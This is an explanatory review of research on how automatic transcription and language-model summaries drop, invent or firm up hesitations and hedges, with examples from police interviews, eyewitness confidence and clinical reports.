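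The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On a clear eight-second recording, the systems Loakes tested had error rates between 0% and 18%. On the rehearsal, the best attempt had a rate of 50%. She concludes that this kind of audio is unsuitable for automatic transcription and that people should do it. But when she and her colleagues gave part of the same rehearsal to 40 human transcribers, only the top 11 got half or more of it right, and the best managed 62%. That is a good argument against relying on the software, but a weaker one for relying on people. (The software is also from 2023, which is old by the standards of this field.)

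### Accents and noise

Recordings of police interviews are usually much clearer than recordings of a band rehearsal. Harrington tested three commercial transcription systems on 32 short extracts from mock police interviews, with two speakers from southern England and two from West Yorkshire. She ran each extract both in studio quality and with added background noise. Amazon's system did best, with error rates from 13.9% for clean southern speech to 26.4% for noisy Yorkshire speech. Noise raised the error rate by an average of eight percentage points across the three systems.

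The difference in overall error rate between the accents was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with four speakers. But with southern speakers the systems mostly left words out, while with Yorkshire speakers they more often substituted other words. They transcribed "muddy" in a Yorkshire accent as "moody" or "much". A wrong word is generally worse than a missing one in a record that someone will rely on.

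Both human and AI transcription made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, according to *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, a 2026 book chapter on the private transcription services that American courts and lawyers use. Software also works less well for speakers with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, according to Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*.

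Background noise may be easier to handle than overlapping speech. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that some current systems have started to match human performance. It describes a study in which Patman and Chodroff compared Whisper and a Meta system with native British listeners, using pub noise and noise with the frequency profile of speech. When people talk over each other in an interview, though, both speakers' words belong in the transcript.

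### Who was speaking

An interview transcript should identify who is speaking, a task called diarization. In the usual method, described in *Indic DiarBench* (2026), software first divides the recording into stretches that each seem to have one speaker, generally by comparing voices. It then runs speech recognition on each stretch. When people talk over each other, a stretch may contain more than one speaker. Overlap also produces short fragments, and speech recognition is often much less accurate on these.

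Overlapping speech accounts for a large share of the remaining errors. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) scored systems on both words and speakers. On one set of meetings, the 32% of segments that contained overlap accounted for about 90% of the total error. Newer kinds of systems don't necessarily do better. VibeVoice, which relies on a language model without separate stages for labelling or separating voices, did significantly worse on overlapping speech than systems with those stages.

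Overlapping speech causes different errors in different systems. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), heavier overlap mainly made the model omit words, and the rate of missing words rose from 12.1% to 28.2%. The developers had trained that model on speech without overlap. *MS-Bench* (2026) tested seven systems and found that they detected most overlapped speech but often attributed it to the wrong person. Between 71% and 93% of it appeared under some speaker's name, but only 31% to 63% appeared under the right one.

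For a summarizer, attributing a word to the wrong speaker is a more dangerous error than dropping it. If the software drops the stray "yeah" from the missing car example, the officer's "So he drove off?" has no answer in the transcript. If it attributes an officer's "yeah" to the witness, the transcript contains a confirmation she never gave, with nothing to show that it is wrong.

### Words that nobody said

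Speech recognisers sometimes output words that correspond to nothing in the audio, which engineers call hallucination. The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcriptions contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Hallucinations were more common for people whose speech contained longer stretches without any voice.

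In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker says that a boy was going to, "I'm not sure exactly", take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, including the hedge, but then added a passage in which someone "killed a number of people".

The 1% figure is now historical, and later work has mostly measured instead how often a system prints text for audio that contains no speech. For Whisper large-v3, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) put this rate at 40.3%, which *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. Rates this far apart for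 one model depend heavily on the test, and neither measures how often a police interview transcript would contain invented text.

Other systems have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper, tested Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR on noise that should have produced no text. They produced text for 25% to 29% of the files, compared with 4.5% for a model the researchers trained to recognise uncertain signals. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained some newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so Whisper's faults can spread to them.

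*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two language models that accept audio directly. The models rarely invented content on one set of relatively clean recordings, but did so in up to 20% of cases on CALLHOME, a noisier set of real conversations.

The most careful human check for invented text is in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026). The team ran seven recognisers on company earnings calls, selected the segments on which the systems disagreed most, and had people listen to 3,611 of them and mark any words with no basis in the sound. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of the transcriptions contained invented or wrongly repeated text. These aren't everyday rates, because the team deliberately picked difficult segments. But these errors weren't confined to silence, and some appeared in transcriptions that were otherwise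 almost perfect.

Most of the inventions were short and repetitive. Ten phrases accounted for 55% of them in the average system, and the common ones included "thank you", "okay", "yes" and "yeah". A language model that graded the inventions for severity rated many as minor. That is reasonable for an earnings call, but if a transcript adds "yeah" after the question "So he drove off?", it records an answer that nobody gave. Barański and colleagues excluded segments in which several people spoke at once, so their results can't show whether overlap makes these inventions more common.

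### Hesitations and the hedges next to them

Recognisers leave out a lot of "um" and "uh", as the 7% figure for Whisper showed earlier. In Harrington's test, more than half of the words that Amazon's system dropped from clean audio were such fillers. Most of the others were short grammatical words, and she judges that the meaning hardly changed in almost all cases.

She is right for most purposes, but not when the speaker's certainty matters, as two of her examples show. One speaker said "I can't really remember", and the transcript has "I can't remember". Another said a journey took half an hour, "something like that", and the transcript leaves out the qualifier. The first speaker may have had a partial memory, and the second was giving an estimate. Both statements became more certain in transcription, before any summarizer processed them.

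Google's system removed more. One speaker said he couldn't really remember some people's surnames, "but I might have known them I don't know". The transcript reads "I can't remember this sentence I don't know", which omits the possibility that he knew these people, presumably what an investigator would care about.

A hesitation can also be mistaken for a word. When a Yorkshire speaker said "Uh can get a bit inebriated", one transcript read "You can get a bit inebriated". The change made an admission about his own drinking into something closer to a remark about people in general.

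Transcription systems can keep hesitations, but that doesn't ensure they get the other words right. CrisperWhisper, which its developers adapted from Whisper to transcribe speech verbatim, invented text in 21% of the difficult segments that Barański and colleagues selected. This was the lowest rate of the seven systems.

### Errors that look like errors

The word error rate counts all mistakes equally, but a reader can catch some of them from the page alone. These examples are from Harrington's own test and from an earlier one in which she and two colleagues ran the restaurant recording through 12 commercial systems:

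| What the speaker said | What the software wrote | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| "cut and chop with staff" | "cutting chocolate stuff" | Nonsense in a conversation about hiring |
| "a sack of potatoes" | "a sacrum tears" | Nonsense |
| "I might have known them" | "I might have known him" | Nothing, but a group has become one man |
| "that would have to be huge" | "that was absolutely huge" | Nothing, but a supposition has become an observation |

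Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, counted the transcription errors that are harder to notice because they still make sense in context. They ran CrisperWhisper on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, each edited to contain only one voice. The word error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words. Of those wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but still fit the context.

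Multiplying these figures gives about two such errors per hundred words spoken. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is three errors a minute, or roughly 90 in half an hour of continuous speech. Many will be trivial, and the rate will vary with the speaker and the system. But this audio had a single speaker and no overlap, so it was easier to transcribe than most interviews.

Human checking won't reliably remove these errors, because nearly two thirds of them also sounded like the word the speaker had used. Checkers also aren't good at judging when a draft would be faster to retype than to correct. Harrington cites an experiment by Gaur and colleagues in which correcting a transcript took longer than typing it from scratch once the error rate reached about 30%, but participants noticed the problem only at around 45%.

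A language model summarizing the transcript has even less information, since it usually doesn't have the audio. It may recognise "cutting chocolate stuff" as a mistake or try to make sense of it, but "that was absolutely huge" contains no sign of an error. A summary could reproduce that sentence exactly, pass any check against the transcript, and still report something the speaker never claimed to have seen.

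For this reason, gaps in a transcript are safer than wrong words. In March 2023, Whisper produced only 21 of the 116 words in Loakes's rehearsal recording, all from the one woman present. That transcript was useless as a record of the rehearsal, as Loakes says, but it added nothing the musicians hadn't said. It also gave no sign that the three men had spoken, so a summarizer would have treated it as one woman speaking alone. By August, Whisper was producing more words than any other system she tried, many of them wrong.

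## How readers judge a speaker from the written page

A reader who has only the written record must decide how far to trust the speaker. Several experiments have given people the same speech in different forms and asked what they thought of the speaker. Written versions change people's judgements, but showing more of the speaker's hesitation on the page doesn't reliably bring readers closer to what listeners think, and sometimes it takes them further away.

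### The same interview, heard and read

Deamer, Richardson and colleagues (2022) reported an experiment from the same project as the findings on police transcribers that Haworth's team published a year later. Both papers are titled *For the Record*. The experiment used three minutes of a real interview with a woman suspected of complicity in a murder in the UK. Thirty people heard the recording and another 30 read a transcript. All were contacts of the research team, and they could replay or reread the extract as often as they liked.

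Readers thought the woman was more anxious, nervous, agitated, defensive and aggressive than listeners did, and less calm, relaxed and cooperative. They were also more likely to say that her account was untrue. But the two groups didn't differ significantly on how credible she was, how plausible her story was, or whether a court should find her guilty.

Oddly, people disbelieved the woman more when they read the transcript, but they didn't find her less credible. The result for truth was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the team made 23 comparisons, so about one result that strong would be expected by chance. Eight of the other comparisons were also significant, and in all eight the woman came across worse on paper. The transcript probably did make her seem more tense, but it is much less clear that it made people disbelieve her.

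Deamer and colleagues deliberately kept the hesitations in their transcript, so this experiment can't show what happens when they are lost. The transcript marked pauses, stress, overlapping speech and sniffs, but it couldn't reproduce the speaker's voice, and this seems to have mattered. When people explained their ratings, listeners remarked 22 times that her emotion seemed genuine, and readers did so twice. One reader wrote, "I'm told she's emotional and crying at various points".

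*The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts* (Tompkinson and Haworth, 2024) added the missing comparison with a plain transcript. The study used two extracts, each about two minutes long, from a mock interview in which a real police officer questioned a man about a fictitious crime. For each extract, 150 people either heard the audio, read a plain transcript of the words, or read a detailed one that also marked pauses, emphasis, overlap, whispering and laughter. Participants rated the man on 21 traits, such as "sincere" and "nervous", and said whether they thought he was telling the truth.

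With the first extract, readers of the detailed transcript judged him more harshly on nine traits, including plausibility, sincerity and nervousness, than did listeners or readers of the plain transcript, whose ratings didn't differ significantly from each other. With the second extract, readers of the plain transcript found him more aggressive, agitated, defensive and angry than listeners did, while readers of the detailed transcript rated him much as listeners did on these traits. Both groups of readers still found him less calm and relaxed than listeners did. The format had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people thought he was telling the truth.

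The reasons people gave for their ratings suggest an explanation. In the first experiment, where none of the man's pauses lasted more than two seconds, readers of the detailed transcript mentioned pauses 39 times and listeners only seven. In the second, readers mentioned them 37 times and listeners 34. He had paused for 2.9, 5.8 and 7.9 seconds in that extract, and two of those pauses came between a question and his answer. Readers and listeners both notice long silences, but a transcript that marks every short pause gives readers evidence that listeners ignore.

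Tompkinson and Haworth offer this only as a possibility, and their evidence is two extracts from one man's interview. How a transcriber marks pauses may also matter. In *Perceptual instability in police interview records* (Tompkinson, Haworth and colleagues, 2023), different ways of showing pauses made readers' judgements of the same interviewee less stable.

Both teams treat the recording as the standard a transcript should match, which is reasonable for a court, but listeners have biases too. In *Sound and credibility*, Bild and colleagues (2021) found that when the audio quality was low, people rated witnesses more negatively and remembered less of their evidence. They also gave the evidence less weight when judging guilt, even when they remembered the key facts equally well. A clean transcript of a bad recording might therefore be fairer to the witness than the recording itself, if the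 transcriber got the words right.

### When "um" looks like doubt

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed a physicist about gravitational waves and sent him an extract to check before publication. The physicist asked him to take out the "ums" and "ers" because they made him look less certain than he had meant to be. Collins objected that the extract would no longer be faithful to what the man had said, but later decided that the physicist was right, and that a transcript sometimes has to leave out sounds to be faithful to the speaker's meaning.

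Collins, Leonard-Clarke and O'Mahoney (2019) tested this in *‘Um, er’*, about 20 years after the interview. Each of 28 people heard one short extract from the interview and read another, with every "um" and "er" typed out. They rated the physicist's certainty from 1 to 10. The average was 8.29 for the audio and 3.64 for the transcript, and all 28 gave the audio the higher score.

The team also gave the extracts to four academics who analyse conversation professionally, and their averages were much closer, at about 8.1 and 7.5. Four other people, without that training, read transcripts with the disfluencies removed and rated the audio and the text equally, at 6.75. The equal ratings fit Collins's explanation, but the group was very small, and it rated the same audio about a point and a half lower than the first 28 people had.

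Removing disfluencies may make people sound surer than they were, but the most serious objection to showing every hesitation in a record is that it can make a confident speaker look doubtful, as the physicist's case shows. An honest witness who says "um" while trying to get the details right could look evasive or incompetent to someone reading the transcript, even though nobody in the room thought so.

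Readers and listeners also disagree about what a hesitation means. In Deamer and colleagues' experiment, one reader took the woman's pauses as a sign that she had rehearsed her answers, while a listener thought she had rehearsed because she said "um" so little. Hesitation is not always unflattering. In *Listener and reader perceptions of um and uh*, people associated "um" with politeness and thoughtfulness as well as hesitancy, but "uh" mainly with hesitancy. A summarizer that turned "um" into "the witness was unsure" would therefore be making its own circumstantial inference.

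### Hesitant speech in court

Research on how courts react to hesitant witnesses goes back to the 1970s. Levon and Yang (2019) credit Conley, O'Barr and Lind with the distinction between "powerful" speech and "powerless" speech, which has frequent hedges and hesitations. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) used a simulated trial and found that speakers who used few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Hedges and hesitations also affected judgments of the defendant's guilt.

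*Well…ah…*, an experiment with mock jurors, bears more directly on rewritten testimony. A prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter. When the interpreted testimony had no hedges or hesitations, 47% of jurors convicted the defendant, compared with 34% when it had them. An interpreter who removed a witness's hedges and hesitations could plausibly affect a verdict, and so could a language model. But the effect depended on the juror's dominant language, and because hedges and hesitations were always included or left out together, the conviction rates can't show which of them mattered.

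The difference between hedges and hesitations matters for a written record. "I think it was Danny" limits what the witness is claiming, while "It was, um, Danny" may not. Vinson and Johnson found that people noticed more hesitations when they read testimony and more hedges when they heard it. If this holds for police transcripts, a verbatim version could draw readers' attention to the "um" and away from the "I think". In the same study, which simulated a student government case, people also gave significantly larger awards for powerless testimony when they heard it than when they read it, although its credibility ratings showed no such difference.

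Making a witness sound firmer doesn't always help her, even leaving accuracy aside. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich, in *She was quite capable of asserting herself*, examine a Canadian rape trial in which the complainant had spoken assertively. They argue that the association between powerful speech and credibility is neither stable nor shared by everyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether hesitation is a good guide to accuracy. If it were, there would be a strong case for keeping it in the record despite the prejudice. *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews* summarizes research in which people reported accurate memories with fewer delays, fillers and hedges than inaccurate ones. But speaking a second language also takes effort, so a witness's hesitation may reflect her English more than her memory.

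Listeners don't make much use of vocal cues to accuracy. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, witnesses spoke faster, louder and with fewer pauses when they were correct, but people judging by the voice alone did only slightly better than chance. *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* draws that conclusion from 680 statements by mock witnesses. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025), people assessed real identifications by witnesses to a staged theft. Those who relied on what the witness had said tended to judge more accurately than those who drew inferences from non-verbal cues or the amount of detail.

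### How sure is "pretty sure"?

Even when a record keeps a hedge, readers may not understand it as the speaker meant it, because people interpret words of probability very differently. *Prior knowledge influences interpretations of eyewitness confidence statements* (Grabman and Dodson, 2018) describes a 1983 study in which doctors and laypeople put numbers on 22 words for how often medical events happen. For 17 of the words, the doctors disagreed among themselves as much as the laypeople did, so familiarity with a subject evidently doesn't lead people to interpret such words the same way.

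Witnesses' statements have the same problem. *Interpreting eyewitness confidence* reports three studies in which people's interpretations varied widely, particularly when a statement expressed low confidence. Even "completely certain" didn't mean the highest level of confidence to some people. Readers therefore agree least about doubtful statements, which a summarizer most needs to preserve.

What readers know about the case also affects their interpretation. Grabman and Dodson showed 181 people photo lineups with the face that a witness had picked and the witness's statement of confidence. Some lineups also showed which face belonged to the police's suspect. Participants had to say how certain the witness was, as a percentage:

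| What the participant knew | Average for moderate statements, such as "I am pretty sure" | Average for strong statements, such as "I am very certain" |
|---|---|---|
| The witness had picked the police's suspect | 66% | 85% |
| Nothing about a suspect | 56% | 76% |
| The witness had picked someone else | 49% | 75% |

The witnesses didn't know who the suspect was, so the suspect's identity couldn't have affected how certain they were. The analysis included only participants who had understood that the witnesses didn't know. The witnesses' wording differed slightly between conditions ("pretty certain", "fairly confident", "pretty sure"), which could explain some of the gap. But in a later experiment the witnesses gave the same percentages in every condition, and knowing who the suspect was still influenced participants.

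Almost everyone who reads a police file knows who the suspect is. An officer may read "I'm pretty sure it was him" as close to certain when "him" is the man under arrest. This kind of certainty inflation happens in the reader's mind, so keeping the witness's exact words won't prevent it.

The reason a witness gives can matter as much as the confidence she expresses. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate, from 50% to 100%, how likely it was that the person a witness had picked was guilty. The average rating was 79% when the witness made only a highly confident statement, such as "I am positive". It was 82% when she added a reason that nobody else could check, such as "I would never forget him", and 69% when she mentioned a visible feature, such as his chin. For moderately confident statements, the reason made little difference.

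Dodson and Dobolyi suggest that when a witness gives a suspect's chin as her reason for identifying him, people look at the chin, see nothing special about it, and discount the witness. This scepticism may be mistaken, because Dodson and Dobolyi also cite research in which people recognised faces more accurately when they could remember a specific feature. A summary that reads "She was positive it was him" leaves out the chin, so readers can't judge whether it was a good reason.

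### The witness's own words

In January 2017, US Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates sent federal law enforcement agencies and prosecutors a memo, *Eyewitness Identification*, on showing photographs to witnesses. Its procedures address several of these problems. When a witness picks someone, the officer should ask her to say in her own words how confident she is. If the answer is vague, the officer should repeat it and ask, "What do you mean by that?" The officer should record the session or immediately write down the answer as close to verbatim as possible, along with any relevant gestures, and the witness should confirm that it is accurate.

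A witness's confidence when she first makes an identification is often a better guide to accuracy than her confidence at trial. Helm and Chen quote rough figures from Wixted and Wells's review of 15 studies: under good conditions, witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right more than 95% of the time, and those who were 0–20% confident were right about 65% of the time. If an officer writes only "She identified the suspect", readers can't tell how confident the witness was.

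The officer can also change the witness's confidence. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, which Grabman and Dodson describe, some witnesses who had picked the wrong person were told "Good, you identified the suspect". About half of them then rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7. Yates therefore recommends that the officer running the procedure not know which photograph shows the suspect. Asking for the witness's own words serves the same purpose, since an officer who offers a phrase may be suggesting how confident to be.

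Witnesses can state their confidence in their own words or on a scale of words or numbers. Newer recommendations favour scales, according to *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*. Its review of the small literature found that words and numbers are equally good at indicating whether an identification is correct. A number would spare readers some guesswork about what "pretty sure" means, but the witness has to supply it. If a summarizer converts her "pretty sure" into "80% confident", it adds precision that she never expressed.

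### When a model chooses the words

In these experiments a speaker chose the words expressing doubt, but a language model that rewrites a statement may choose different ones. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models choose such words when the correct level of doubt is known. They gave each model 100 simulated predictions of an event's probability and had it pick the best description of each from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Another set of phrases described how uncertain the prediction was.

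The models generally picked the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the numbers rose. They were considerably worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. Giving them the summary statistics, so they didn't have to calculate them, didn't solve the problem. The subject also affected their choices, so a model might describe the same numbers differently for a flood and a cancer diagnosis. Most of the nine models were small, and larger or newer ones may do better.

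The consistency could mislead people who check a model's work. An officer who runs the same statement through a summarizer twice and gets "likely" both times may take this as a sign that the word is right. The readers in the experiments above were judging human speakers, so their reactions don't show how much they would rely on a confident sentence if they knew a model had written it.

### Which signs of doubt to keep

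The case for keeping hedges is the strongest because the speaker chose them, they limit the claim, and a reader can't recover them from the rest of the sentence. Readers interpret hedges inconsistently, which is a reason to quote them exactly, since a paraphrase adds the summarizer's interpretation to the reader's. But the experiments on police interviews don't measure the harm of losing hedges, because even the plain transcripts kept the interviewee's words. A summary that turns "I think Danny took the keys" into "Danny took the keys" changes the statement much more than any version those readers saw.

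There is less reason to keep fillers in the text that most people will read. They mislead readers about how certain a speaker is, and they take up a lot of space. The linguistics blog Language Log estimates that hesitations, restarts and similar events make up 10–30% of the tokens in an accurate transcript of spontaneous speech. But restarts shouldn't be cut along with the fillers, because a restart can change what the speaker is claiming. The missing-car witness's restart, "no, he was going to", takes back an accusation.

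Long silences before an answer are probably worth marking and short pauses probably aren't, though the evidence for this distinction comes from one man in a mock interview. Marking stress is doubtful too, because readers in Deamer and colleagues' study mentioned it six times when explaining their judgements, while listeners never did. It is harder to say whether to mark laughter, because Tompkinson and Haworth tested it only in combination with the other features. Leaving laughter out may make a joke read as a confession, but typing "[laughs]" can make a nervous suspect look callous.

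## Controlled tests of models rewriting and summarizing hedged text

Researchers measure how often language models drop or change hedges by giving them texts whose hedges are already known and comparing the output with the source. Most of these tests use science writing, news or clinical notes. Across the tests, models often change how firm a claim sounds, usually by making it firmer, but the measured rate varies widely.

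### Counting hedges in articles and summaries

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to measure this in summaries. They had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, cutting each from 600 to 700 words to at most 200. GPT-4 then labelled the expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries by type, such as "epistemic" ("It may be raining") or "condition" ("If it rains, we'll stay in"). For each label in a summary, software found the most similar passage in the article and checked whether it had the same type of label.

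About two thirds of the labels in the summaries had a match, as did about half of the labels in the corresponding article passages. Conditions matched least often, at about a third in either direction. There were few of them, but losing one can be serious, as with the suspect who said he would put his hands up if there was enough evidence.

The summaries had more hedges than the articles, with about 27 labels per thousand words compared with about 15. Counting hedges is therefore a poor test, because a summary can evidently contain many hedges without attaching them to the claims that were hedged in the source.

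The labels were unreliable. Two linguists found that only 59% of GPT-4's first annotations were correct. After several rounds of correction, the figure was about 80%, but that came from a check of two articles. The match rates are therefore a weak estimate of how well GPT-4 preserved doubt. Later studies compare individual claims instead.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion with a simple formula. Let c be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The difference between a source and its rewrite is:

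δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

δ is positive when the rewrite is firmer than the original and negative when it is weaker. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ, and the inflation rate is the share with a positive δ. If a model rewrites ten sentences and makes four firmer and two weaker, its distortion rate is 60% and its inflation rate is 40%. Neither rate measures the size of the change, so a slight strengthening counts as much as turning "possibly" into "definitely".

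Nobody can measure c directly. Belem and colleagues tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but the scores bunched near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a finding that results "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it.

They therefore had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. The texts were labelled Text A and Text B, with nothing to indicate which was the original. The model reasoned about the signs of certainty in each, then picked an answer on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both answers favoured the same text, the milder one counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged.

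To check the judge, the researchers asked 129 American adults with university degrees to compare a total of 240 pairs of texts in the same way. The participants had all passed a screening test by giving the majority's answer to at least four of five practice questions, but their agreement with one another was still only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, compared with 0.47 for the judge, so the judge predicts the average reader's opinion better than a randomly chosen reader does. The judge can still be wrong about a particular pair, and many pairs may have no answer that most readers would accept.

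The judge also reports changes in certainty where there may be none. In a trial, an earlier version detected 91 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made firmer and 99 of 100 that they had made weaker. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, nine of them toward greater certainty. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly, since the researchers often disagreed about them. Even so, a false alarm rate near 13% would be enough to produce the lowest rate in the main results, though not the highest.

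### Results for single sentences

The main test used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group selected for being uncertain. Five models paraphrased the sentences from both sources. They also rewrote the scientific ones in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray ones in plain language for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which the judge found any change in certainty:

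| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The 75% figure, which people are most likely to quote, comes from asking a model to write like a journalist. One source sentence said that some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make wounds regenerate, and Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered". The figure includes slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news rewrites that the judge rated clearly firmer or weaker, the rates fell to between 4% and 16%. With one of the older classifiers, the rates for the five models were between 29%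 and 42% on the same task, and between 3% and 6% on plain-language X-ray sentences.

The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how it is measured, but its direction is more consistent. Most of the models made sentences firmer 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them weaker, and four of the five still made them firmer more often than weaker when only clear changes were counted.

Part of any such imbalance could arise because a very tentative sentence has little room to become weaker. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. In the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain sentences. In one, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our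 analysis proves".

Another example is closer to what can go wrong when summarizing a witness statement. A study reported that three in four participants "perceived" some advertisements as breaking a rule on alcohol, and Claude wrote that they had "identified" the advertisements as violating it. The new verb presented the participants' opinion as a correct observation, although the original sentence contained no "may" or "possibly" to delete.

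Some models didn't lean towards certainty. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama strengthened and weakened science claims about equally often, and Llama weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of its news rewrites, with 15% becoming firmer and about 31% becoming weaker.

Larger models were not reliably better. The rate for Anthropic's models in news rewriting fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but on paraphrased X-ray sentences it stayed between 27% and 29% regardless of size. Gemini improved a little with size on both tasks, while the full-size GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smallest version on news. The tests ran between March and May 2026, and companies have released newer models since.

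### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Case records often go through several rewrites, as when a social worker summarizes a colleague's summary. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. They compared each version with the original sentence.

Most of the change in scientific sentences happened in the first paraphrase, but the number of X-ray sentences made firmer kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Weakening didn't increase in the same way and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

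The changes at each step could be small. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions this became "may be present", and finally "are present". Someone who checked each version only against the previous one might well accept the change from "could be" to "may be", and would then compare the next version with a sentence that already expressed less doubt.

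It isn't clear why the two kinds of text behaved differently. The X-ray sources had about three times as many hedging words for their length, so there was more hedging to lose, but Belem and colleagues present this only as a possible reason. They also had no chain of human rewrites for comparison. A social worker could go back to the original document, unlike the models, which were given only their own previous version.

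### Possible pneumonia

Du and colleagues tested longer clinical documents. They took 200 documents of each of six types, including sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports, and full pathology reports. Using fixed rules instead of a language model, they extracted 9,184 pairs, each with a condition or finding (the target) and its qualifying words (the cue). Every cue belongs to one of five levels.

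The following example is constructed. A report says that there is no pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) and that atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) is likely. It also mentions possible pneumonia and an adrenal nodule of indeterminate nature, and asks for a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). A model then summarizes it:

| Level in the source | Source | Summary | Result |
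|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Level kept |
| Probable | Likely atelectasis | Possible atelectasis | Weaker |
| Possible | Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia | Asserted as definite |
| Indeterminate | Indeterminate adrenal nodule | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| Non-asserted | Rule out pulmonary embolism | Likely pulmonary embolism | Firmer, but not definite |

The summary mentions four of the five targets, so its target retention rate is 80%. Of those four, it keeps the original level of certainty for one, asserts one as definite, makes one partly firmer and weakens one, so each of these measures is 25%. Leaving out the adrenal nodule lowers the retention rate but doesn't affect the other measures.

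Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b rewrote the real documents as handoff summaries for the next clinician and as plain-language versions for the patient. With ordinary instructions, they kept between 33% and 55% of the targets. Of the targets they kept, only 34% to 46% stayed at the same level of certainty, while 38% to 45% became definite assertions. Another 4–6% became more certain by a smaller amount, and about 1–2% became less certain.

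In the worst case, Claude's plain-language versions for patients kept 33% of the conditions and preserved the level of certainty for 34% of those, so only about 11% of the original conditions appeared with their level of certainty unchanged.

### What counts as a lost hedge

These results depend on how the benchmark recognises a hedge in the model's output. Du and colleagues find the targets in the output by looking for the same words, a normalised form of them, or a phrase with the same code in a standard medical vocabulary. They don't explain how they then determine the level of certainty.

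If the researchers search for the same cues they used on the source documents, some reworded hedges will look like lost ones. Their full list includes "may be", "may represent" and "may reflect", but not "may have" or "there is a chance of". Under that list, "You may have pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis. A shorter table in the same paper does include plain "may", so which rule applies is unclear. The two lists also differ on "suspicious for", which is "probable" in one and "possible" in the other.

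This matters most for the patient versions, in which the models had to replace technical language with everyday words. Those versions had the lowest rates of preserved certainty, which may reflect both real loss and ordinary rewording that the benchmark failed to recognise.

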